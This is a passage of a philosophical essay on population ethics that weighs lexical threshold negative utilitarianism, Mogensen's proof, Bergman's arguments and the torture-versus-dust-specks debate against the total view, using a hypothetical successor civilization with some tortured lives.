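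The numbers needed are no larger than those in the example civilization, which has 10^16 members. If a tortured life is as bad as a trillion pinpricks, then one pinprick for each member is as bad as 10,000 tortured lives. Negative utilitarianism would therefore permit torturing nearly 10,000 people to spare everyone else a pinprick, even if someone had adopted it to protect the civilization's 10,000 victims.

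Gustafsson thinks the case is especially damaging because the blissful outcome is better by almost any standard: it is more equal, its worst-off people are better off, and it contains less torture. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, which Magnus Vinding published a day later, points out that the blissful outcome is also better on a threshold view, where no number of pinpricks is as bad as a century of torture.

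Vinding then removes the bliss, so that everyone gets a neutral century followed by a slight pain. Classical utilitarianism now also implies that the outcome with torture is better, once the population is large enough. He argues that classical utilitarians got the original case right by accident, because the bliss happened to be in the better outcome. He adds a case in which the torture comes with pleasure for others. Either everyone gets a neutral century and then a tiny pain, or one person is tortured for a century while everyone else gets 50 years of tiny pains, 50 years of equally intense tiny pleasures, and two more tiny pleasures at the end. For a classical utilitarian, the 50 years of each cancel out, and with enough people the two extra pleasures outweigh the torture.

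Gustafsson answers in a footnote that if the pleasures are as intense as the pains, most people should be glad to have them. That may be true, but it does not help the person being tortured, and she is the reason the case is disturbing. Vinding's cases show that classical utilitarians have no advantage over threshold views when torture is weighed against trifles. They show less about the example civilization, where a tortured life is weighed against a trillion splendid lives.

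### What the threshold measures

Defenders of this view define the threshold differently, which affects who counts as a victim. Some set it by intensity, so that any experience above a certain severity counts, however good the rest of the person's life is. Mogensen considers the whole life instead. Southan's *Summary: The weight of suffering* describes his view as holding that there is some level of lifetime suffering that no amount of well-being "experienced by others" can counterbalance. The restriction to others leaves open the possibility that the sufferer's own later happiness could make up for a terrible week.

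Whether founders set the threshold by the intensity of suffering or by the whole life could make a large difference in a successor civilization. Suppose that, besides the 10,000 tortured lives, one member in a million has a single hour of equally intense agony during an otherwise very good life. That is 10 billion people, and 10 billion hours of agony. If the tortured lives last 70 years each and the torture never stops, they contain about 6 billion hours, so most of the agony would be in good lives. Founders who set the threshold by intensity and counted hours would conclude that preventing the isolated hours does more good than rescuing all 10,000 victims, while those who set it by the whole life would put the 10,000 first.

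A third test is whether the sufferer would accept the trade. In the comments on a 2021 forum post also called *Against negative utilitarianism*, a defender of suffering-focused views suggests that trading pain for a later reward may be fine if you never regret it, but not clearly fine if some moments are so bad that you regret it while they last. This would answer much of Ord's objection about trades that are good for everybody, because a runner who is glad to be running despite burning lungs never crosses the threshold.

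The weakness of this consent test is that people's answers depend on when you ask them. The same commenter expects that many people who had agreed to torture in return for bliss would want it to stop after a few seconds, whatever they had been promised, and that he might want the deal after all once he had tasted the bliss. Infants and most animals cannot weigh such an offer. A civilization that designed its own members could design some who never withdrew their consent, which would satisfy the test without reducing their agony.

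Another option is to add up suffering across people until the total reaches the threshold. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, a blog post replying to the view's recent defenders, explains why this fails. Once the total is at the threshold, one more person stepping on a Lego brick is worse than any amount of joy is good, which is the pinprick problem again. A small pain today could even be permissible or impermissible depending on whether somebody broke a leg 10,000 years ago. A workable threshold therefore has to apply to each experience or life separately.

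### Ranking outcomes like words in a dictionary

A simple model shows that it is consistent to say that happiness has value, that it can outweigh some suffering, and that no amount of it can outweigh torture. Each outcome gets a pair of numbers (*S*, *H*), where *S* is the number of tortured lives and *H* is the value of everything else, counting a very good life as +1. Combining two groups means adding their *S* values together and their *H* values together. The outcome with the lower *S* is always better, and if *S* is the same, the one with the higher *H* is better.

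Here are five outcomes, ranked from best to worst:

| Outcome | Pair |
|---|---|
| 10^16 very good lives, none tortured | (0, 10^16) |
| Empty universe | (0, 0) |
| 10^20 miserable lives just above the threshold, scored at −1 each | (0, −10^20) |
| 9,999 tortured lives and nobody else | (9,999, 0) |
| The example civilization | (10,000, 10^16 − 10^4) |

The example civilization ranks last, though adding good lives would still improve it, because *H* would rise while *S* stayed the same. Under this ranking, any two outcomes are comparable, and if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

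The table also shows that LTNU must treat one tortured life as worse than any number of lesser sufferings, such as miserable lives just above the threshold. According to LTNU, enough happiness can outweigh lesser sufferings, but nothing can outweigh a tortured life. Anyone who accepts both claims has the same commitment, because if some number of lesser sufferings were worse than one tortured life, the happiness that outweighed them would also have to outweigh the tortured life, which is the smaller evil.

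### Bergman's missing premise

Aaron Bergman, who writes about ethics for the effective altruism community, used this kind of model in 2025 to argue that utilitarians can accept a threshold without giving up utilitarianism. He lists five premises that make up the total utilitarian view:

1. What makes an act right is its consequences.
2. The only thing that matters in itself is welfare, meaning pleasure and suffering.
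3. Welfare matters equally, whoever has it.
4. The value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it.
5. The best outcome is the one with the most welfare.

Bergman's pairs are a counterexample to the common assumption that anyone who accepts these premises must let enough happiness outweigh any suffering. Outcomes are ranked only by the sum of welfare, regardless of whose it is, yet no increase in *H* makes up for an increase in *S*.

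He argues that utilitarians need a sixth premise to reach the usual conclusion. The premise is that all welfare lies on a single number line, where every bad has an opposite good of the same size and enough copies of any good exceed any bad. Real numbers have these properties. If a pinprick is −2 and a day at the beach is +15, then a torture scored at −2 billion is outweighed by about 133 million days at the beach. But to use real numbers is already to assume that torture belongs on the same line, and none of the five premises implies that.

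Bergman accepts some numerical comparisons. He thinks that suffering for twice as long is twice as bad, and that fifty people enjoying a massage is exactly 25% better than forty. But he doubts whether differences in intensity can be given numbers, such as by saying that torture is a thousand or a million times worse than a pinprick.

An obvious reply appeals to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions acts as if they gave every outcome a real-number score and maximized the expected score. Bergman, who says he got this theorem wrong in an earlier debate with the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, now answers that a threshold violates one of the conditions, continuity. Continuity requires that some gamble between a very good and a very bad outcome be exactly as good as a middling one. Bergman rejects this when the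 very bad outcome is torture, and he accepts that avoiding even a tiny probability of torture then takes priority. He argues that this is still rational because nobody could lead a person with these preferences through a series of trades that left them worse off by their own standards.

Some readers thought Bergman had merely changed the meaning of "utilitarian." One commenter said the word means that enough good can make up for any bad, and asked why Bergman didn't call himself a deontologist, someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their results. Another pointed out that the view already has a name, lexical threshold negative utilitarianism. The complaint has some merit, because Bergman counts as a "sum" any way of combining welfare that treats people alike and registers every gain, while many utilitarians mean ordinary addition. If they write ordinary addition into the fourth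 premise, the conclusion about torture follows, but then that premise is the one that needs defending. The Center's critique makes a similar complaint about Ord, who takes for granted that pains can be added as real numbers.

So the argument removes one reason for thinking that happiness must be able to outweigh torture, but it gives no reason to think that no amount of happiness can. Bergman offers a thought experiment to support that second claim.

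### The chooser who lives every life

One thought experiment involves a chooser who is perfectly informed, including about exactly what every experience feels like, makes no mistakes in reasoning, and cares only about her own pleasure and suffering. She will live through every life in whichever outcome she picks, so the best outcome for her is the one with the best total, and her self-interest coincides with total utilitarianism. The question is whether she would accept 70 years of the worst conceivable torture if it were followed by an arbitrarily large amount of bliss, lasting until the end of the universe.

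Bergman would not accept torture in exchange for any amount of happiness, and he doesn't think he would if he were perfectly rational either. He imagines someone asking him after the torture whether it had been worth it, and answering that it was a terrible mistake. If the chooser would refuse, no amount of happiness makes the package good for her, and by the utilitarian's own reasoning it is not good overall.

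The chooser gets all the good herself, so if she still refuses, the reason cannot be unfairness or the use of one person for another's benefit.

But we lack the chooser's perfect knowledge, so we have to guess her answer. Bruce Tsai, who commented on drafts of the argument, thinks she should accept. He points out that if 10^10 years of bliss and 10^100 years both strike you as clearly too little, you can't tell whether no amount would be enough or whether you just can't grasp numbers that large. Another commenter said he would take the deal "in a heartbeat". According to the 2021 forum post, evolution may also have made our worst experiences far more intense than our best ones, and future minds might have pleasures that are as extreme as torture and that nobody alive can imagine. Bergman says the thought experiment is not a proof. He would be largely satisfied if opponents agreed with his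 reasoning and said they personally would accept a lifetime of being boiled alive for enough happiness afterwards.

If everyone in the example civilization lives for 70 years, the chooser would go through 700,000 years of torture and 7 × 10^17 years of very good life. In one block, the torture would last more than twice as long as our species has existed, and refusing seems only sensible. Spread evenly, it would come to about one second every 32,000 years. I suspect that many people who would refuse the block would accept the scattered seconds, although the total time and the intensity are the same. Bergman is unsure whether a very brief moment of extreme suffering crosses the threshold. People who refuse one offer and accept the other are responding to how long the torture goes on without relief, which supports a threshold set by whole lives better than one set by intensity.

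### Tragic choices and package deals

Bergman also thinks that utilitarians tend to overlook what their theory recommends. Every moral theory has to deal with tragic choices, in which somebody allows or causes suffering because it is the only way to prevent more or worse suffering. He contrasts these with packages, in which somebody creates torture that would not otherwise have existed, along with enough pleasure to balance it. If happiness can outweigh any suffering, creating a being who is boiled alive for a trillion years would be an improvement, provided that enough happy beings came with it. Bergman reports that many of his utilitarian friends recoil from this trade, and that very few genuinely embrace it.

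Whether the example civilization is a package or a tragic choice depends on the alternative. It is a package compared with an empty universe, but if it replaced a human future that would have contained more tortured lives, it would be a tragic choice, and the right one even under LTNU.

As with Omelas, some of the horror at Bergman's picture of people building torture chambers may come from seeing the victims used. Ord adds that a utopia founded on the forced suffering of innocent people would still seem wrong if it had less suffering overall than the society it replaced, which a theory that only minimizes suffering cannot explain. A better test of Bergman's claim is to imagine that a universe containing the example civilization could come into being by chance, with nobody to blame for the suffering of the 10,000. People who still think it would be better if nothing had come into being are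 judging the outcome, and their judgement supports LTNU more directly than a reaction to torture chambers does.

### Suffering that falls just short

The most serious replies compare one suffering with another. Gustafsson's second counterexample targets thresholds of severity. In one outcome, everyone gets a century of bliss, and then one person has the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone gets a century of pain just short of severe. The threshold view implies that the second outcome is better. Vinding answers that this is less strange than it sounds if the threshold marks the difference between discomfort and real pain, and that the example relies on a sharp threshold, which some lexical views don't have.

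Tsai put a similar case to Bergman. You can either allow 70 years of suffering beyond the threshold, followed by a trillion happy human lives and a trillion happy pig lives, or shorten that suffering by one hour, in which case the two trillion lives that follow will all be filled with suffering that barely falls short of the threshold. If every hour beyond the threshold has priority, you should shorten the suffering. The post *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* presents the problem as a mugging, in which somebody threatens to inflict extreme suffering on one person unless you inflict slightly milder suffering on a million others. The mugger then keeps raising the number of others, and you may never refuse, however high it gets.

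According to the post, accepting a view like this means preferring worlds with more total suffering. Bergman replies in a comment there that this assumes what is in dispute, since on his view the world with extreme suffering has more suffering in the sense that matters. He is right about the wording, but the cases are just as uncomfortable without it, because it is hard to accept two trillion lives of near-torture to avoid one hour of extreme suffering.

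A whole-life threshold handles Tsai's case better. A life with seventy years of torture minus one hour still falls below the threshold, so *S* is 1 either way and the two trillion happy lives determine which outcome is better. But the problem returns if the choice is between one life just below the threshold and trillions just above it.

Bergman called the objection important. He suggested that suffering below the threshold might feel radically different from suffering above it, which fits his idea that the happiness needed to compensate for suffering rises without limit as the suffering approaches the threshold. After further thought, he wrote that he had moved "nontrivially (though certainly not all the way)" toward believing he was wrong that some suffering can never be outweighed. His point about the missing premise does not depend on that view.

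Several people in these discussions suggest a fallback view, that happiness can outweigh torture but only in astronomical amounts. Suppose that one tortured life cancels ten trillion very good ones. The example civilization then scores about −9 × 10^16, which is still worse than an empty universe, even without lexical priority. If only one life in a hundred trillion were tortured, the 10^16 members would include 100 victims and the total would be about +9 × 10^15. Somebody who held the weaker view could then welcome the civilization, while a believer in LTNU would still think it worse than nothing.

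## Mogensen's derivation of a threshold from weaker premises

Thought experiments about torture persuade only people who react to them in the intended way. Mogensen's "The weight of suffering" instead supports LTNU with a proof from five premises that many people would accept before hearing of the view. None of these premises is that happiness cannot make up for torture. The paper appeared as a working paper in 2022 and in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2024. Mogensen does not claim that we should accept LTNU, and Southan reports that Mogensen finds it counterintuitive. He wants to know what people who reject it must believe instead.

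### What the proof sets out to show

In the proof, every life has a level of lifetime welfare, and a zero level separates lives worth living from lives that are not. Good lives are above zero and tortured lives are far below it. The proof also uses lives that are almost but not quite worth living, which Mogensen calls "lousy". A lousy life might contain slightly more boredom and disappointment than pleasure, but no agony.

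Write *T* for one tortured life and *L* for one lousy life, so that 5*L* is a population of five lousy lives. A plus sign puts groups together, "≻" means "is better than", and "≽" means "is at least as good as". LTNU then says that for any existing population *X* and any group *Y* of good lives,

*X* ≻ *X* + *Y* + *T*

In words, adding nobody is better than adding the good lives together with the tortured one. Suppose the founders of the example civilization create its members in 10,000 batches of a trillion, with one tortured life in each. Every batch makes things worse, so the finished civilization is worse than having no civilization at all.

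Because the proof concerns whole lives, it does not support a threshold set by intensity. It also does not address how people should act. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's comments on the paper, Magnus Vinding calls the name LTNU unfortunate because the principle does not imply utilitarianism of any kind. It only compares tortured lives with happy ones, and someone who accepts it can still think that murder or the violation of rights is comparably bad.

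### The five premises

Three of the premises concern the structure of the ranking:

- **Completeness:** for any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Separability:** adding the same unaffected people to two populations never changes which is better.

Separability lets founders who are comparing two designs for a civilization ignore the ancient Egyptians, whose lives neither design affects.

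The torture premise says that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lousy lives. Its appeal comes from the alternative, which Mulgan (2002) presented as an objection to the total view in *The Reverse Repugnant Conclusion*. He imagined a world in which ten billion people live in excruciating agony. On the total view, a world with a vast enough number of people whose lives are almost worth living is worse. If a tortured life scores −1,000,000 and a lousy life −0.001, ten billion tortured lives add up to −10^16, and more than 10^19 lousy lives are worse. Mulgan called this the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion because it mirrors Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living is better.

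The outweighing premise is that adding good lives to the world, however many and however excellent, makes things worse if we also add enough lives below zero, meaning lives that are not worth living. It applies to every level below zero, including the lousy level.

### From three tortured lives to one

The first half of the proof shows that if three tortured lives are worse than any number of lousy lives, then a single tortured life must be too. Many people would deny this about a single life.

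Assume the opposite. Completeness then implies that one tortured life is at least as good as some number of lousy lives, say 1,000. The argument continues like this:

1. *T* ≽ 1,000*L*, by assumption.
2. Add a tortured life to both sides. By separability, 2*T* ≽ 1,000*L* + *T*.
3. Go back to step 1 and add 1,000 lousy lives to both sides. By separability, 1,000*L* + *T* ≽ 2,000*L*.
4. By transitivity, 2*T* ≽ 2,000*L*.
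5. Repeat the process once more to get 3*T* ≽ 3,000*L*.

But three tortured lives were supposed to be worse than any number of lousy lives, including 3,000. So the assumption must be false, and one tortured life is worse than any number of lousy lives.

The same reasoning works, with more repetitions, if the torture premise is about ten billion tortured lives instead of three. People who accept the premise because ten billion is so large therefore can't restrict it to large numbers unless they give up one of the structural premises. Conversely, someone who is certain that one tortured life is not worse than 10^100 lousy ones has a reason to doubt the premise about ten billion.

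### From lousy lives to happy ones

The second half is shorter. Let *Y* be 10^16 very good lives. By the outweighing premise, some number of lousy lives, say 10^20, would be enough to make the whole addition a bad one:

*X* ≻ *X* + *Y* + 10^20*L*

The first half of the proof showed that one tortured life is worse than 10^20 lousy ones. By separability, replacing the lousy lives with the tortured one makes things worse still:

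*X* + *Y* + 10^20*L* ≻ *X* + *Y* + *T*

By transitivity, *X* ≻ *X* + *Y* + *T*, which is LTNU. Making *Y* larger or happier would not change this ranking, because by the outweighing premise enough additional lousy lives would outweigh it, and one tortured life would still be worse than all of them.

The threshold in the conclusion is the level of misery used in the torture premise. Anyone who thinks that enough lives at that level are worse than any number of lousy lives has thereby set a threshold there.

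One premise holds that enough lousy lives outweigh any amount of happiness, and the other that no number of lousy lives is as bad as the torture. A critic could say that anybody who accepts both has already put torture in a different class from happiness, and that the proof only makes this explicit. The proof is still useful, because most people who find both premises plausible have not noticed that they conflict with the idea that happiness can outweigh torture.

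Mogensen also concedes that people may be less confident of the outweighing premise if they imagine lives that are only just not worth living, and the proof applies the premise to exactly those lives. It is easier to believe that enough miserable people would outweigh any utopia than that enough people with marginally bad lives would.

### Giving up part of the structure

Mogensen thinks the most serious problem with LTNU is what it seems to imply about extinction, and he judges each way of rejecting the proof partly by whether it avoids that problem. Vinding objects that Mogensen repeatedly calls the implications of LTNU "disturbing" but never says the same about the implications of rejecting it, which may be more disturbing. Vinding has a point, because every way of rejecting the proof commits people to something that many of them would find hard to believe.

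Mogensen cannot take seriously giving up transitivity, and he thinks separability is nearly as secure. Ranking populations by average welfare would violate separability and block the proof, since 10,000 tortured lives hardly lower the average of 10^16 lives. But it would also imply that if every existing life were torture, adding people whose torture was slightly milder would be an improvement, because it would raise the average.

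Completeness is easier to doubt. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, suggests that perhaps neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius. But if they had been exactly equal, Bach would have become the greater genius by finishing *The Art of the Fugue*, which seems implausible. So perhaps they were not equal either, and populations could be incomparable in the same way.

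Without completeness, someone can deny that one tortured life is worse than 1,000 lousy ones without saying that it is at least as good, so the step from three tortured lives to one fails. But the second half of the proof still works for whatever number *m* of tortured lives appears in the torture premise. It gives a weak form of LTNU, on which no group of good lives can make up for *m* tortured lives.

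Mogensen suggests that ten billion is a reasonable value for *m* because Mulgan used it. The example civilization has only 10,000 tortured lives, so the weak form with this value does not imply that it is worse than nothing. But ten billion is small compared with the number of people who may exist. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10^28 expected future people. If one in a trillion of them had a tortured life, as in the example civilization, there would be 10^16 tortured lives, a million times the threshold. The rate would have to be below one in 10^18 for the expected number to stay under ten billion.

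Denying completeness gives the example civilization only a limited defense. Mogensen points out in a footnote that a weaker conclusion about a single tortured life does not need completeness. If one tortured life were at least as good as some number of lousy lives, the five steps above would still lead to a contradiction, because only the initial assumption relied on completeness. So one tortured life is not at least as good as any number of lousy lives, however large. Adding one tortured life, together with any group of good lives, therefore never leaves the world at least as good as it was. The same reasoning applies to the example civilization's 10,000 tortured lives.

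Founders who give up completeness can therefore deny that their civilization is worse than an empty universe, but they cannot say that it is better or even equally good. That is little use to successionists, who want to recommend such a civilization. Baker (2024), in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, finds both verdicts wrong. He thinks a population with one hellish life and ten trillion heavenly ones seems good overall. Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, also builds a theory on incomparable populations, but says in a footnote that he now has serious doubts about whether incomparability is possible.

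### Accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion

Defenders of the total view can already answer the proof by accepting the three structural premises and the outweighing premise, rejecting the torture premise, and tolerating the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. According to Mogensen, the population ethicists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson say they cannot see what is repugnant about that conclusion. Mogensen says nothing new about the conclusion itself, but he suggests that the proof may be a reason to accept it and to judge the total view less harshly.

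How hard the reverse conclusion is to accept depends partly on where the zero level of welfare is. Defenders of the original Repugnant Conclusion often say that a life barely worth living is better than it sounds. Mulgan argues that this makes the reverse conclusion worse. Nebel asks us to suppose that the lives of most affluent Westerners are barely worth living. A life that just fails to be worth living might then be only slightly worse than theirs. The total view would imply that a large enough population of people with such lives would be worse than billions of people who spend their entire lives being tortured.

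People who accept the reverse conclusion but still want to avoid Parfit's original one have a further problem. Baker shows that, given separability and transitivity, the following three claims lead somewhere few people would want to go:

1. Some number of heavenly lives, say ten billion, is better than any number of barely good lives.
2. Enough barely good lives can outweigh any number of lousy lives.
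3. For any number of tortured lives, some number of lousy lives would be worse.

Claims 1 and 2 imply that the ten billion heavenly lives outweigh any number of lousy ones. Together with claim 3, the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, they imply that the same ten billion lives outweigh any number of tortured lives, even 10^100. Baker regards this as absurd and calls it the Repugnant Elitist Conclusion. The total view avoids it by rejecting claim 1, so it accepts Parfit's conclusion as well as Mulgan's. On that view, enough tortured lives could outweigh the ten billion heavenly ones.

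Given completeness, either *m* tortured lives are worse than every number of lousy lives, or some number of lousy lives would be worse than the *m* tortured lives. If neither were true, the tortured lives would have to be exactly as bad as some number of lousy lives, say a million. But adding one more lousy life would make that population worse, so a million and one lousy lives would be worse than the torture, which contradicts the assumption that no number would be.

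The middle position therefore requires incomparability too. Mogensen adapts the second half of the proof to show that, if the outweighing premise is true, a universe with *m* tortured lives is not at least as good as an empty one, whatever else it contains. People who take this position can deny that a civilization with that much torture is worse than an empty universe, but they must accept that nothing could make it better than one.

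### Lives that justify any number of lousy ones

The remaining option is to reject the outweighing premise and hold that some lives are so good that adding them would be worthwhile no matter how many lousy lives this also created. Lexical total utilitarianism implies this. Nebel defended a view by that name in 2015, and Mogensen also credits work by Erik Carlson and Teruji Thomas.

Like the total view, it adds up everyone's welfare, but it gives each life two scores. One is for the important parts of a life, which might include autonomy, knowledge and friendship, and the other is for trivial things, such as mild sensory pleasures and discomforts. In the simplest version, the population with the higher important total is better, and the trivial totals only break ties.

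Suppose the scores are as follows:

| Life or population | Important | Trivial |
|---|---|---|
| One excellent life | 1 | 0 |
| One lousy life | 0 | −1 |
| One tortured life | −1,000,000 | 0 |
| One excellent life and 10^100 lousy ones | 1 | −10^100 |
| The example civilization | about 10^16 | 0 |

An empty universe scores zero on both. Any tortured life is worse than any number of lousy lives, so the torture premise is true. But one excellent life with 10^100 lousy ones is better than an empty universe, so the outweighing premise is false and the proof fails. The example civilization is also better than an empty universe, because the tortured lives reduce its important total by only about a millionth.

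The model in the previous section also used pairs of numbers, but its first number counted only tortured lives, so no good could make up for them. Lexical total utilitarianism puts the best things in life on the same scale as torture. Both views deny that trivial pleasures can make up for torture, and they disagree only about whether better goods can. The proof can't settle that question, because it depends on the outweighing premise, which a lexical total utilitarian rejects.

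Thomas's *Some Possibilities in Population Axiology* (2018) gives another reason to take such theories seriously. Several theorems seem to show that no axiology can satisfy all our firmest intuitions about populations, but some of them assume something about the structure of welfare that we needn't accept.

The theory implausibly implies that one excellent life makes up for 10^100 lousy lives, meaning lives not worth living. Nebel agrees that the simplest version is too extreme, and proposes that an advantage in important goods should outweigh any loss of trivial ones only if it exceeds some fixed amount. If that amount were 10, one excellent life with 10^100 lousy ones would be incomparable with an empty universe, but eleven excellent lives would still justify any number of lousy ones. In a later version of Mogensen's paper, which Baker quotes, Mogensen allows that this implication may strike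 us as "most repugnant of all". Thornley, in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, adds that lexical views must either rank some good life above any number of slightly worse ones or leave the ranking of populations radically incomplete.

Mogensen thinks the outweighing premise matters even if no one cares about LTNU, because most creatures that can fare well or badly are small animals. Roughly 10^16 ants are alive at any time, which is also the population of the example civilization. A cod can produce a million young, almost all of which die before they can reproduce. If such brief lives are slightly worse than nothing, and enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones, then the suffering on Earth could easily outweigh the happiness. An optimist who rejects the outweighing premise can reply that the best human lives make up for all this suffering.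 Baker doesn't share the intuition behind this reply and worries that it depends on speciesism, an unjustified preference for our own species.

Successionists who choose this option must also say what makes their successors' lives good. Nebel notes that hedonists, who think that only pleasure and pain matter, cannot use the theory unless they give some pleasures or pains lexical priority over others. Suppose the successors are 10^16 contented minds with no knowledge, friendship or autonomy, whose only good is mild pleasure. Their important total is zero, so a single tortured life among them would make the civilization worse than an empty universe.

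## The view that enough good can outweigh any suffering

On the total view, even those mild pleasures would outweigh the tortured life if there were enough of them. Many people consider this a reason to reject the view. Its defenders have an argument that starts by comparing only large harms with small ones, without considering happiness.

### Torture and dust specks

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and blogger, asked his readers to choose between two events, neither of which would affect them personally. In one, a single person is horribly tortured for fifty years. In the other, 3^^^3 people each get a speck of dust in the eye, which irritates it for a fraction of a second until they blink.

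The carets stand for arrows in a notation for huge numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows make a tower of powers, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows make a much taller tower, so 3^^^3 is a tower of 3s with 7,625,597,484,987 layers. A tower with only four layers gives a number with more than three trillion digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about eighty.

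In the comments on *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”* (2008), Yudkowsky insists that the specks have no distant consequences, such as car crashes. Otherwise the choice would be easy, because among so many people even an extremely small chance of a fatal crash would mean an unimaginable number of deaths. He still thinks the specks are worse when irritation is their only effect.

*How bad is the torture option?*, a reader's comment on the original post, tries to put a finite figure on the torture. It assumes ten perceptions a second and a doubling scale with twenty degrees of discomfort, which makes a moment of torture about half a million times as bad as a speck. Fifty years contain about 16 billion such moments (the comment mistakenly gives 1.5 billion), so the torture equals roughly 8 × 10^15 specks. The example civilization has 10^16 members, so on these figures one speck in the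 eye of each member would be worse than fifty years of torture for one of them.

### The additive argument

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, points out that several philosophers with no sympathy for utilitarianism agree with Yudkowsky. The post's simplest argument has six steps:

1. A mild pain is bad.
2. Infinitely many mild pains are infinitely worse than one.
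3. So infinitely many mild pains are infinitely bad.
4. A very intense pain is not infinitely bad.
5. Whatever is infinitely bad is worse than whatever is not.
6. So infinitely many mild pains are worse than one very intense pain.

In a follow-up, *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*, Bentham's Bulldog explains that infinity is only shorthand for a large enough finite number. If a speck has badness *s* and the torture has badness *t*, any number of specks greater than *t*/*s* is worse in total than the torture. The specks don't have to be equally bad, as long as each one adds at least some fixed minimum.

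One way out is to deny that the badness of the specks adds up without limit. If the first speck has a badness of 1, the next ½, the next ¼ and so on, the total never exceeds 2. But then the badness of a speck in your eye depends on how many strangers in other galaxies have one too, which Bentham's Bulldog finds hard to believe. Yudkowsky makes the same point about lives. The value of saving one does not depend on how many other people exist on the far side of the universe, and saving three is worth three times as much as saving one. The forum post *Separate people have independent value* argues that a view takes separate people fully seriously only if it counts five people being tortured to death as five times as bad as one. In the example civilization, the ten-thousandth tortured life would then be as bad as the first. The total view can still approve of the civilization because it also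 counts each good life in full.

Believers in LTNU will reject step 4, or at least the assumption that torture and specks share a scale. Bentham's Bulldog defends the step mainly by asking how a small increase in pain could take its badness from finite to infinite, which is the worry behind the spectrum argument. The comment on Yudkowsky's post relies instead on the limits of the brain, which can have only so many perceptions a second, each only so unpleasant. This defense is weaker because we can't work out from a limit on what a brain can feel how many specks are as bad as the worst it can feel, and Bergman objected that people assume such a number must exist. The additive argument therefore makes explicit what believers in LTNU must accept, but other arguments are needed to show that they shouldn't accept it.

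Some opponents reject adding up harms altogether. A commenter on the post by Bentham's Bulldog notes that a trillion radio waves cannot knock an electron loose as a single gamma ray can, and that a trillion raindrops at 20°C never add up to the heat of a plasma bolt. Dust specks and torture likewise activate different nerve fibers, the commenter argues, and no number of weak signals produces agony. This is true, but Yudkowsky never supposed that anyone feels all the specks together. Just as raindrops too cool to burn anyone can still flood a town, small harms spread across many people can still add up to a large total.

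### From harms to happiness

Even if the additive argument succeeds, it does not show that happiness can outweigh torture. Someone who cares only about minimizing total suffering can agree that enough specks are worse than torture and still deny that any amount of joy makes up for either. To reach a conclusion about successors, we also need the premise that, for any number of specks, some amount of happiness would outweigh them.

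That premise is hard to resist. Suppose everyone who gets a speck also gets a wonderful day that they would otherwise have missed. Hardly anyone would turn down the day because of the speck. The rest of the argument runs as follows:

1. Some number of specks, *N*, is worse than one person's torture.
2. Enough wonderful days outweigh *N* specks, so a world with both is better than an empty one.
3. Replace the *N* specks with the torture. By the first step, and separability, this is an improvement.
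4. So a world with one person's torture and enough wonderful days is better than an empty one.

The additive argument reverses the second half of Mogensen's proof because it ranks the two harms in the opposite order. Defenders of LTNU reject its first step but accept its second, that happiness can outweigh specks, while people who only minimize suffering accept the first step and reject the second.

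One could also object to the replacement. In the second step, each person's day makes up for that person's own speck. After the replacement, all the happiness goes to people other than the torture victim. Popper, who was especially opposed to outweighing one person's pain with another's pleasure, could accept the speck for the sake of the day and still object to the replacement. He would have to reject separability, because on his view how much a harm worsens an outcome would depend on who gets the happiness that comes with it.

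### How bad a tortured life would have to be

Yudkowsky says he chose 3^^^3 because it is large enough to make the mathematics unnecessary. He thinks that with a number that large, we can ignore what the events are and ask only whether the one being multiplied is good or bad. The example civilization has only a trillion very good lives for each tortured one, so it is good on balance under the total view only if *d* is below about 10^12.

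If all lives last equally long and each second of a life contributes equally to its value, *d* is also the number of seconds of very good life that cancel one second of torture.

| *d* | Very good life needed to cancel one second of torture | Share of the civilization's good that the 10,000 tortured lives cancel |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 17 minutes | One billionth |
| A million | 12 days | One millionth |
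| A billion | 32 years | One thousandth |
| A trillion | 32,000 years | All of it |

Many people would accept a second of torture for 32 extra years of splendid life. If they are right, and if seconds of torture simply add up, the civilization passes easily. But anyone who would refuse the chooser's torture in one block and accept it in scattered seconds has reason to doubt that they do. The civilization also passes comfortably on the scale in *How bad is the torture option?*, where *d* would be about half a million if an average moment of a very good life were only as good as a speck is bad. But the scale's twenty degrees of discomfort are a guess. With about forty, the same doubling would bring *d* to around a trillion, and nobody has measured which number of degrees is closer to the truth.

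The total view also affects how founders should design a civilization. Suppose *d* is a million, and the founders can prevent all the torture by making the civilization smaller by one part in 100,000. They would lose 10^11 very good lives, while the torture is as bad as losing about 10^10. On the total view, the larger civilization is therefore better, despite its 10,000 victims, even though the people left out of the smaller one would never exist and so could not regret it. A defender can answer that 10^11 is roughly the number of human beings who have ever been born, and that it would be strange to treat that many splendid lives as a minor benefit just because the civilization already had many more.

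### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

That defense relies on how good the lives are, but the total view doesn't require them to be good. Compare the following two civilizations, again with *d* at a million:

- The first has 10^16 very good lives and no torture. Its total is 10^16.
- The second has a trillion tortured lives, and 10^22 lives barely worth living, each worth a thousandth of a very good one. Its total is 10^19 − 10^18, or 9 × 10^18.

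The second scores 900 times as high. Population ethicists call this result the Very Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, any paradise is worse than some world with a vast number of terrible lives and an even larger number of lives barely worth living. This conclusion is worse than Parfit's original one, in which nobody in the larger population suffers terribly.

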